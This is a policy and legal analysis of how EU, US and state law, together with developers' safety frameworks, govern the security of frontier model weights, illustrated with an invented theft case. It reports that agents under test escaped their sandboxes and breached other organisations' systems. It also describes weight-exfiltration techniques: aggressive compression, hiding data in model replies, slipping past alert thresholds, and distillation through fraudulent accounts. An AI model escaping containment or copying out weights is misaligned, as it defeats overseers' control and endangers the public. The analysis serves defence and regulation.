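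The security commitment does not cover a model if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. This exception could exempt many models. It makes sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one that is already free. For similar reasons, the commitment ends once a developer publishes or securely deletes a model's weights.

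The exception is hard to apply because a model may be weaker than an open model at most tasks but better at one dangerous task, such as finding software flaws, and the Code doesn't explain how to compare them. The exception also covers more models whenever someone releases a stronger open model, so one company's release can immediately end another company's security commitment. Article 55 of the Act has no such exception, so an exempt developer would still have to provide adequate protection, though it could argue that very little is adequate for such a model.

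Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must give the AI Office a report that includes the Security Goal, the measures taken and any outside security reviews. National security law is the only permitted reason for redactions. Signatories also review their overall framework at least once a year. The AI Office can therefore see a developer's security before any theft, which the ICO usually cannot. ONR approves Sellafield's security plan, but the Code does not require the AI Office to approve a developer's, so the developer has no approval to rely on later and the AI Office is not committed to a view.

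The experts who led the drafting had expected these duties to apply to between 5 and 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations within a few years, and recommended expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff. With many more providers, the AI Office would have less time for each report.

### Fines and other powers since August 2026

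The European Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which also announced a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The 3% rate lies between the 2% and 4% maximums that the ICO applied to the two Capita companies.

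The Commission can fine a provider for inadequate protection only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. When setting the fine, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, proportionality, and any commitments the provider made under the Code. Before deciding, it must share its preliminary findings with the provider and hear its answer. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a provider that appeals risks paying more.

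The Commission can also fine a provider for giving incorrect or misleading information, or for refusing access to a model it wants to evaluate. These rules may be easier to enforce than the security duty, just as Sellafield's missed annual checks were easier to prove than inadequate protection.

Accounts differ on how far the other powers go. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model among the available measures, together with requests for information, evaluations and orders to reduce risks. This contradicts Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, who told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are "the height" of its powers. Scannell's practical objection is stronger. He said that a restriction may achieve little if the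 model remains available on the internet. If weights were stolen, a recall would take the model away from paying customers without affecting the thief's copy.

The AI Office intends to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and to use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough. ONR took a similar approach with Sellafield. Close supervision can improve security faster than a penalty, but it produces few published decisions that could show other developers what "adequate" means.

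### The first requests to developers

The Commission soon began using its power to demand information. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received requests. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which draws on a Euractiv report, those requests concerned copyright, while a smaller group of leading developers received questions about security. The Commission asked this group for evidence of measures to prevent the theft of a model "by either people or other AI systems".

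During the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, so that second possibility was no longer entirely hypothetical. Nobody reported that the agents took their own weights. But the Code recommends sandboxing to stop a model from copying its own weights out, and a developer that cannot keep a model inside a sandbox has reason to doubt that defence.

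On 9 October, the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss such incidents. Five days later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said publicly that the AI Office had sent requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as the recipients. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient. One topic was whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

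Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or a finding that either company had broken the law.

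### Does the Act protect a model before its release?

The companies may have a strong legal defence. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover either incident because both happened during tests. Article 2(8), as the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces it, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

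This dispute matters for weight theft as well as for escaping agents. A model's weights are worth stealing long before customers can use the model. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. If the exemption covers that whole period, a thief could take a finished frontier model while its developer had no security duty under the Act.

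The simplest of several arguments for a narrower exemption is that the last sentence of Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", and an agent that attacks a real company is acting in the real world. But the developers meant to test their models in isolation, so it is a stretch to call an accident a test under real conditions. The argument also does not apply to weights stolen from a laboratory's own servers, where no model has escaped.

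Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes developing a model from using it. Companies increasingly use unreleased models for their own work, including writing software and designing the next model. The Act applies to providers that put an AI system "into service", which it defines to include supplying a system for the provider's "own use in the Union". On this reading, the exemption ends when a company starts using the model internally, even if it never sells the model. An exception would remain for systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and Pistillo accepts that testing before internal use is arguably exempt too.

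This reading has two weak points. First, the phrase "putting into service" applies to AI systems, while Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models, which the Act covers when they are placed on the market. Second, a developer that uses a new model only at its offices in California may not be using it "in the Union". Pistillo calls the question open and compares the Act unfavourably with California's law, which expressly mentions internal use.

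The Commission has come close to Pistillo's position but has not committed to it. It told MLex that internal use, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, "might" count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks lawmakers would have to update the Act if the exemption turns out to be broad, because the danger begins when the technology exists, not when the public gets access to it. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, argues that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that reaches the real world.

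The purpose of the exemption supports both sides. According to Recital 25, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, the Act should not interfere with research before a product exists. That makes sense for a university group whose prototype harms nobody if it fails, but less sense for a finished frontier model, because if stolen it is as dangerous to outsiders the day before its release as the day after.

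The Code partly fills the gap. Under it, signatories protect their models "along the entire model lifecycle", and its measures for unreleased weights would make little sense if they began only at release. But the Code is a voluntary way of meeting the Act's duties. If the Act imposes no duty before release, the Commission probably could not fine a signatory for breaking this part of the Code. The signatory could also argue that it lacked fair notice. That argument failed in *Wyndham*, but it would be much stronger here because the regulator itself has said only that the law might apply.

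### When the weights contain personal data

The GDPR has no equivalent exemption for commercial development, and Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules in place. If a model's weights are personal data, Article 32 of the GDPR requires appropriate security for them as soon as they exist.

Model weights might themselves be personal data, because models sometimes memorise parts of their training text. Researchers have got language models to reproduce real people's names and contact details. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through ordinary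 questions, even by accident. Authorities must decide case by case, considering every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a different view in a July 2024 discussion paper, arguing that a large language model does not store personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into fragments and turns the relationships between them into numbers, so the model holds no record about any particular person. On this view, storing a model is not processing personal data, although collecting the training text and producing answers about people can be.

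Hamburg describes the technology largely correctly, but its legal conclusion does not follow easily from that description. A compressed file also contains no readable names, yet it is still personal data if anyone can open it and read the names. The Board's approach, which depends on what people can recover from a model, fits this ordinary understanding of personal data better. It also fits the Court of Appeal's ruling in DSG Retail, where the security duty depended on whether the organisation holding the data could identify people. The Board's opinion guides national authorities but does not bind courts.

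Even if Article 32 does cover a model's weights, it would probably require less protection than a dangerous model needs, because the relevant risk is the one from processing personal data. If a model has memorised a few thousand telephone numbers, that risk might justify encryption and access controls, but hardly the isolated networks and specialised hardware of SL4 or SL5. A cyberattack using the stolen model could seriously harm people whose data was never in it, but it would be difficult to describe that harm as a consequence of processing personal data. Oddly, the law could also apply to the maker of a harmless chatbot that has memorised personal data, but not to a developer that removed all personal data from a model capable of designing weapons.

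### California and New York

American state laws rely mainly on public disclosure. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including those from their internal use of models. The framework must also describe how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

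SB 53 does not set a minimum level of security. As at Sellafield, a company can break the law by departing from its own plan, and as in the SolarWinds case, the authorities can check specific public statements about security. But unlike ONR, California does not approve the plan first, so each developer decides how much to promise. This gives developers a reason to be vague, because a company that describes its security in general terms is harder to penalise than one that commits itself to particular measures.

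Penalties go up to $1 million per violation. For a developer with $1 billion in revenue, that is 0.1% of revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% in the EU. A single violation would cost far less than a serious improvement in security, so the law's effect depends more on the embarrassment of breaking a published promise and on what customers, investors and other authorities do with the information.

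SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, so OpenAI did not have to report what its agents had done. If a thief copies a frontier model's weights but nobody has yet been hurt, the developer may likewise have no duty to tell California. By contrast, when customer data is breached, companies in California often have to notify the people affected even if nobody has been harmed.

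New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, both states require large developers to publish frameworks that cover their cybersecurity practices. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter, at 72 hours.

The amendments made the New York law more like California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how legislators replaced a test based on computing power with California's $500 million revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A revenue test is simple to apply, but revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A small company with a very capable model and few sales could fall below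 the threshold, although its weights would be just as useful to a thief as a larger company's.

New York may eventually go further than California because of the regulator it chose. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amended law gives the state's Department of Financial Services, which has regulated the cybersecurity of banks and insurers for almost a decade, broad powers to make and enforce rules. The department could use those powers to turn a duty to describe security into more specific requirements. But Congress might replace the state laws. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes a tension between New York's separate standard and the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law.

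### Federal measures

The US federal government has focused mainly on keeping model weights from foreign actors. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued its first export control on model weights. It required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the department announced that it would withdraw the wider rule containing the control and would not enforce it.

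An export control would have given limited protection against theft, because it governs only what a developer deliberately sends abroad. It might still have improved security indirectly by making companies keep track of where their copies of the weights were.

In 2026 the government turned to an executive order of 2 June, which relied on a voluntary framework, and a directive of 12 June, which temporarily restricted access to two Anthropic models. Restricting access limits who may use a model through its developer, but it does not stop a thief from copying the weights.

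### What the developers have promised

The developers' own policies are the most specific documents on weight security, and the laws now give some of them legal effect. Under each of the three best-known policies, the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and must give stronger protection to any model that crosses a threshold. The policies describe that protection differently.

Anthropic describes its security requirements by the attackers they are meant to stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 includes a standard called ASL-3, which the company first applied that month to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution against the model helping with chemical and biological weapons. ASL-3 is meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders. It is not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, or "sophisticated insiders", who are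 broadly people whose work gives them lasting access to the systems that handle weights. Anthropic excluded these insiders just before the standard took effect.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses RAND's security levels to describe protection. It recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Pistillo reports that Google defines the SL4 group as models that could replace any of its research teams working on AI capabilities, at a comparable cost.

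OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists controls, such as layered defences and strict access management, but does not set a target on RAND's scale. A model with "High" capability must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability must also have them during development.

| Developer and policy | How it sets the level | Target for a model that could help with biological weapons | Main limit |
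|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Named classes of attacker | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders | Excludes targeted state operations and sophisticated insiders |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | RAND level for each dangerous capability | About SL2 | SL3 and SL4 only for models that speed up AI research |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Categories of control | Its "High" security standard | No named attacker or RAND level to measure against |

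Developers set different security targets for the same danger. Anthropic's standard for a model that could help with biological weapons comes close to SL3, while Google DeepMind's framework recommends SL2 for a comparable model. RAND had warned of this when it criticised frameworks that let each organisation define its own requirements. The difference is also hard to explain by risk, since the public would suffer equally whichever company lost the model.

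The developers' policies are particularly weak on insiders. Anthropic's policy excludes some insiders, and Google DeepMind's SL2 target does not cover insiders because RAND's scale addresses them only from SL3. The EU's Code requires every signatory to name insider threats in its Security Goal, so a company that did only what its published policy recommended might fall short of the Code. However, a company may well do more than its policy requires, and Google has long experience of defending itself against capable attackers.

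Google DeepMind also warned that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures, and OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A reasonable argument for these conditions is that the public gains little if one company secures its model at great expense and another lets an equivalent model leak. But if every developer waits for the others, the whole industry can lag, as Hand warned in *The T.J. Hooper*.

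Developers change these policies often, and the changes do not always add protection. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which rates nine leading companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers. Those promises had made the security targets more credible, because a company that could not meet a target would have had to pause development. California's law now penalises a developer for breaking its published framework, but the developer can change the framework first.

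Outsiders have little evidence of the security level that any company has reached. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, places its fictional leading developer at about SL2 and working towards SL3. This is an informed guess about a composite company, made without an inspection and before Anthropic applied ASL-3. A company's own announcement that it meets a standard is only weak evidence that it does, as Sellafield's mistaken assurances to ONR showed.

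The AI Office should be in a better position, since it can read signatories' reports and the outside security reviews attached to them. The Act requires it to keep trade secrets confidential, and it shouldn't publish weaknesses in systems that hold frontier models. But it could publish which classes of attacker each company has named in its Security Goal. This would tell an attacker little but would show the public whether any developer is trying to withstand attacks by a state.

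## How would a regulator judge the theft of a frontier model?

The European Commission has not yet ruled on what "adequate" protection for model weights means, so this section works through a case to show how a decision might go. The company, the theft and the regulator are invented, but the regulator relies on real benchmarks and research.

### An invented theft

Larkfield is an AI developer with annual revenue of $8 billion. Its newest model can find and exploit software flaws with little human help, so Larkfield sells access only to customers it has checked. The model's trillion 16-bit weights fill a two-terabyte file. In its published framework, Larkfield promises to protect the model against criminal groups and insiders.

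In February 2026, Larkfield hired a red team, specialists who attack a client's systems to find weaknesses. The team found that a finished experiment had left a copy of the weights on a research server. Any of 300 engineers could read the copy without anyone else's approval. Larkfield set a deadline of 30 June to delete surplus copies and start requiring a second person to approve access. In June it postponed both changes until December because researchers had complained about delays.

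On 5 October, an engineer who had accepted $400,000 from a criminal group let it use his account. The group compressed the leftover copy to 125 gigabytes, a sixteenth of its original size, and sent it out over three days. Larkfield's network raised an alarm only if a server sent out more than 50 gigabytes in a day. A different alert, about the engineer's account reading the whole weight file, reached the security team within an hour. Larkfield aimed to examine such alerts within four hours, but nobody opened this one for five days. Two weeks later, someone offered the model for sale on a criminal forum. Nobody has yet traced an attack to the model.

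The regulator must decide whether Larkfield's security was appropriate to the risk. It applies the factors in Article 32 but counts harm to anyone, including people whose data Larkfield never held. No existing law sets exactly this test, although the EU's AI Act comes close.

### State of the art

The regulator would first ask which protections against this kind of attacker existed in October 2026. RAND designed SL3 to stop crime syndicates and insiders, so its SL3 benchmark is the obvious place to look. At that level, RAND recommends that more than one person approve sensitive access to the weights, and that people as well as software monitor that access. It also recommends an insider-threat programme and tests in which a red team plays a dishonest employee. SL2 already includes keeping every copy of the weights on a few controlled systems.

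Larkfield could object that RAND's list is not law and that RAND never meant it as a compliance regime. The regulator could accept this and still use the list as evidence, as the ICO used NCSC guidance against Capita. RAND wrote that its benchmarks can help show whether an organisation "consistently falls short of experts' expectations". The experts it consulted disagreed only about the details of SL3, such as whether to add or remove a few measures.

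*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has the most demanding list. It is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers, data centre operators and government specialists. Under the draft, developers would keep weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas inside a network that has no outside connections. Only tested and approved software could run there, hardware would limit how much data could leave, and two people would have to approve important operations. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

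| Measure | Where it appears | Available in October 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Few copies of the weights, on controlled servers | RAND, from SL2 | Yes |
| Approval by a second person, and an interface that hinders copying | RAND, from SL3 | Yes |
| Insider-threat programme | RAND, from SL3 | Yes, though private companies cannot vet staff as thoroughly as governments |
| Hardware limit on outgoing data | RAND, from SL4; SL5 draft | Partly; a data centre may need a new layout |
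| Confidential computing | RAND, from SL4 | Partly; current chips leave gaps |
| Shielded buildings for an isolated network | SL5 draft | Only after years of planning and construction |
| AI chips that protect weights even from physical attack | SL5 draft | No; chip makers must design this in before production |

Confidential computing has gaps. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor to isolate their memory and check their software, and chip makers' security claims exclude physical attacks. A developer cannot close these gaps quickly by spending more, because new chips take years to design.

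Larkfield could have prevented this theft by deleting a file and requiring a second approval, without new chips or a shielded building. The regulator would therefore find that suitable measures were available.

### Compression and the limit on outgoing data

Larkfield's alarm is harder to judge. At just under 50 gigabytes a day, the group would have needed about 40 days to copy out the full file, which might have given the security team time to notice. It needed only three days because it had compressed the file.

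*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies how compression could help a thief steal a model's weights. Companies already compress models about two- to fourfold to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed model to work quickly. A thief doesn't, and so can compress the weights much further and repair the damage later with extra training. The paper's method sorts small groups of weights into clusters, then stores only which cluster each group belongs to and the typical values for each cluster. It then compresses the remaining errors in the same way.

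The researchers cut the storage for a small model of 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After repair training on about 0.01% as much text as the original training used, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. A model with 7 billion weights received much less repair training, and compressing it about tenfold lowered its score from 70.5% to 48.5%. A model with 70 billion weights seemed to allow 160-fold compression, but the researchers measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not how well the compressed model worked.

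They also estimated how long a theft would take if the attacker controlled a company's server but had to hide the weights inside the model's replies to fake customers:

days needed = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model in bits and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the data each user receives per day, N is the number of fake accounts, and s is the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. The researchers assumed a model of 1.8 trillion weights, up to 200,000 fake accounts, up to a tenth of each reply for hidden data, 32-fold compression and a 0.1% daily chance of detection. With the upper figures, the formula gives these results:

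| What each user receives daily | Days without compression | Days with compression | Chance of success without compression | Chance of success with compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 | 188 | 0.2% | 83% |
| The same text and one image | 118 | 4 | 89% | 99.6% |

Compression can therefore turn a theft that takes months into one that takes days. These estimates are rough because the researchers assumed that the daily chance of detection stays the same however active the attacker is, and they ignored the computing work of compression, which a defender might notice. They also excluded thieves with physical access, such as an employee who can carry the weights out on a storage device without needing to compress them.

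The study appeared nine months before the theft at Larkfield, so the regulator might fault the company for not lowering its alarm threshold. That finding would be weak if it rested on one experiment with small models, because nobody had yet turned the result into standard guidance. But ordinary fourfold compression was common well before 2026 and would already have cut the 40 days to 10, which Larkfield could have worked out without foreseeing the thieves' method.

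Compression also weakens the hard cap in the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if a model is much larger than the outputs its users need. If a cap made stealing Larkfield's full file take two years, stealing a copy compressed 16-fold would take about 46 days. Larkfield could get back to two years by lowering the cap 16-fold, but then legitimate work might not fit under it.

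A watermark could show which copy of a model leaked, although it would not prevent the theft. Microsoft never established this for its stolen key. Brown and colleagues added a hidden watermark to one layer of a model to record when and where that copy was in use. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training, but nobody tested whether it would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it. Because adding a watermark takes so little time, a regulator could reasonably ask why a developer had not used one.

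A developer can also check whether replies to customers contain hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) estimates that such checks could lengthen a theft from two days to more than a year. A follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), found that some very slow leaks still escaped detection over 250 replies. Such slow leaks may make it hard to steal a whole model, but they are fast enough to steal a small secret such as a password. Neither method would have caught the Larkfield thieves, because they sent the file straight from a research server.

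### Cost

None of the published benchmarks gives prices. RAND says only that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next, so the regulator would have to rely on Larkfield's own planning documents, as the ICO did with Capita. Suppose Larkfield had estimated there that the approval system would cost $20 million, or 0.25% of its annual revenue. Larkfield could have afforded this, and deleting the leftover copy would have cost almost nothing.

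It would probably argue that the main drawback of restricting access was slower research. This is a serious argument, because researchers who wait for approval run fewer experiments, and a competitor may release a better model first. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. But RAND also noted that a restricted interface eases the conflict between security and research speed, since researchers can experiment with a model without being able to copy it. The regulator could ask why 300 engineers needed read access to a file that nobody was using, without deciding how many people should have access.

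The SL5 draft would require much more. Staff could not write and run code interactively inside a Weight Enclave, and each enclave would have to fit in one building, which might make it impossible to train a model across several sites. A regulator would be unlikely to consider these restrictions proportionate for stopping a criminal group when much cheaper measures would probably have been enough.

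It is hard to take a company's size into account when the danger comes from the model. The ICO expected more of Capita because it was large. If a start-up with revenue of $50 million had built the same model, the $20 million system would have cost 40% of its revenue, yet the stolen weights would be just as useful to criminals. The start-up would have a better argument under the ICO's approach than under the Sedona test, where lack of money is no excuse, but it could still have deleted the spare copy.

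### Nature and severity of the risk

The ICO could measure the severity of the Capita breach by the number of people whose data the attackers took, which was 6.7 million. The thieves at Larkfield took no personal records, and anyone who relies on a computer could become a victim, so the regulator would have to measure severity by what the model can do.

The best evidence of the danger would be tests of the model from before the theft. If they showed that it could break into well-defended networks, the regulator would compare it with models that anyone can download, because the theft matters only to the extent that it gives criminals something new. The regulator would also consider how easily the thieves could remove the model's refusals and how soon downloadable models would catch up. Criminals could do great damage with a model six months ahead of those, but the theft would add less danger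 once they caught up.

These judgements are less certain than a count of records, because developers design many of the tests themselves and a model that scores well in a test may do less well in a real attack. Larkfield's own framework would help the regulator. If the company had placed the model in its highest category for cyberattack risk, it could not easily call the model harmless after losing it. But relying on these frameworks would give developers a reason to classify their models as less dangerous, just as companies have a reason to set easy targets for answering alerts.

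Larkfield might also argue that heavy compression had damaged the stolen copy. That is possible, given how much the model with 7 billion weights lost when compressed. But the published tests measured general knowledge and text prediction, so they do not show how much hacking ability would survive, and the criminals could improve their copy with more training. The ICO rejected a similar argument from Capita, which said its stolen files were too disorganised to use. A regulator that looks at potential harm would probably still rate this theft as very serious, even before anyone had traced an attack to the model.

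### Prior knowledge

The red team's report is the strongest evidence against Larkfield. It described the leftover copy and the missing approval eight months before the thieves exploited both, so the regulator would not need to infer what a careful developer should have known.

Larkfield would point out that it had decided to postpone the repairs and had recorded why. The tribunal in DSG Retail's case respected a decision to keep outdated software, but DSG had discussed that risk with specialists and tried to make the software safer. Larkfield recorded only the researchers' complaints about approvals, which were no reason to keep a spare copy, and it took no temporary precautions.

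The company's published framework would also count against it, because there the company promised protection against criminals and insiders, the two kinds of attacker who succeeded. The unanswered alert would count against it as well. The transfer took three days, so an analyst who met the four-hour target could have stopped it when only a small part of the file had left, and part of a model is worth much less to a thief than the whole.

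Without the red team's report, the regulator would have to show that Larkfield should have learned of the danger from general sources. That would not be hard to show for a large developer. The SL5 draft's acknowledgements list OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, though this does not mean that they endorse everything in it. People who help to write such documents cannot easily say that their companies had never heard of the risks.

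### The decision

The central finding might read:

> Larkfield did not provide security appropriate to the risk. From February 2026 it knew that 300 employees could copy a model with dangerous cyberattack abilities, and that one existing copy served no purpose. It could have deleted that copy at once and introduced a second approval, or an equivalent safeguard, at a cost it could easily bear. It postponed both without reducing the risk in the meantime. It also failed to examine an important alert within its own target time. We make no separate finding about the limit on outgoing data. We do not find that Larkfield had to meet SL4 or SL5.

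Every part of this finding has a counterpart in the Capita decision. The regulator only needs to agree that the harm could be very large and that the missing precautions were cheap, so it doesn't have to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

### If the thief were a state

The verdict would be the same if a foreign intelligence service had bribed the same engineer and taken the same leftover copy. Leaving an easy route open is no less negligent when a capable attacker uses it, as the ICO's decision against LastPass showed.

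Now suppose Larkfield had fixed everything in the red team's report and fully met SL3. The intelligence service spends two years on the operation. It gets one of its own people hired, uses a software flaw nobody else knows about to silence the alerts, and copies the weights from the main servers.

Larkfield could hardly say that it had no reason to expect a state to try to steal its model. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that training runs cost close to $1 billion and that export controls restrict the necessary chips, so a state might well prefer to steal a finished model. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that Chinese companies could obtain American AI technology through cyber intrusions and insiders, among other ways.

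It is much less clear what Larkfield should have done about it. SL4 relies partly on confidential computing, which still has gaps. The SL5 draft came out only seven months before the theft, too late for anyone to put up the buildings it describes. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Expert witnesses might not settle the matter, because the experts RAND consulted were so divided about SL4 and SL5 that each side could find a qualified expert to support it.

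The regulator could avoid some of this by asking whether Larkfield had started on the slow measures. RAND advised in 2024 that organisations needing several security levels within a few years should begin the slowest work early. A regulator can check from contracts and plans whether a company had reserved a suitable building or told its chip suppliers what it needed. The duty applies whether or not an attack succeeds, so the regulator could fault Larkfield for doing nothing even if an early start would not have prevented this theft. If Larkfield had made reasonable progress, the regulator would have little ground for a penalty.

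The remaining possibility is that no available protection was good enough. Larkfield could then say that it had done everything feasible, and Article 32 supports this by referring to the state of the art. The regulator could reply that Larkfield chose to keep such a dangerous model on servers connected to the internet, even though RAND had warned that ordinary commercial security could not defend a connected system against a determined state. The regulator might then have to decide whether Larkfield should have had the model at all, a kind of question the ICO never had to consider about Capita's administration of pensions.

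### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers without accessing the weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese companies against its Claude models. MiniMax had more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot AI more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek more than 150,000. The three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

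The total averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which may not look unusual for a busy customer. RAND's SL3 includes a limit on requests from any one set of credentials, but that would not stop someone who can keep opening accounts. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and the same narrow kinds of question. A regulator would therefore look for this kind of monitoring, which is more like a bank's fraud checks than like protecting a file.

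In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory on this kind of copying. It names six Chinese companies and recommends countermeasures. A developer that ignored its recommendations would be in a similar position to Capita, which had not followed published advice on tiering.

The case would be weakest on the severity of the harm. Brown and colleagues note that models copied through distillation usually perform much worse than the original. Anthropic warns that the copies are unlikely to keep its safeguards. This is plausible, but Anthropic is the injured party and supports export controls. Toner considers several other causes of Chinese AI progress at least as important as distillation. A regulator would struggle to show how much of a rival's dangerous capability came from the copied answers. It would also have to weigh the burden on honest customers, since stricter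 checks could turn some away.

### Unauthorised access to a restricted model

In April 2026, a small group in a private online forum started using Claude Mythos Preview, a cybersecurity model that Anthropic had released only to selected testers. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the release, using the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor. Fortune (2026) reports that the group guessed the model's web address with the help of information that hackers had earlier taken from the AI training company Mercor. The members reportedly did not use the model for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's systems.

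Existing decisions cover most of this. Regulators have repeatedly held organisations responsible for access through suppliers, and a web address that outsiders can guess offers little protection. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* similarly criticises Anthropic for relying on a contractor's environment where it needed technical controls. A regulator would ask whether each user had to prove their identity and how quickly Anthropic could have detected an unauthorised user.

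The harm is easier to contain than after a theft of weights, because the developer can close the account and read the logs. A regulator would count this in the developer's favour only if the developer acted quickly. Bloomberg reported that the group still had access about two weeks after the launch, and even brief access could be enough to find serious flaws in other companies' software.

### Stolen know-how

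Appropriate security is hardest to define for algorithmic insights, the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. These insights are valuable; Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But someone may be able to explain an insight in a short conversation, so a limit on outgoing data offers almost no protection.

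The researchers identified 44 ways to steal insights. The experts they consulted were most worried about people, including employees who reveal too much at a conference or to a friend. Even amateurs could use several of the methods, because these relied on mistakes such as exposed passwords. Internal AI assistants are a newer risk. An assistant that can search all of a company's code may reveal a secret project to staff who aren't allowed to see it.

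The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the second of five levels, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. The third adds formal compartments with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments and employees face strict travel rules. The fifth allows no remote work on protected insights and may require staff to live on site.

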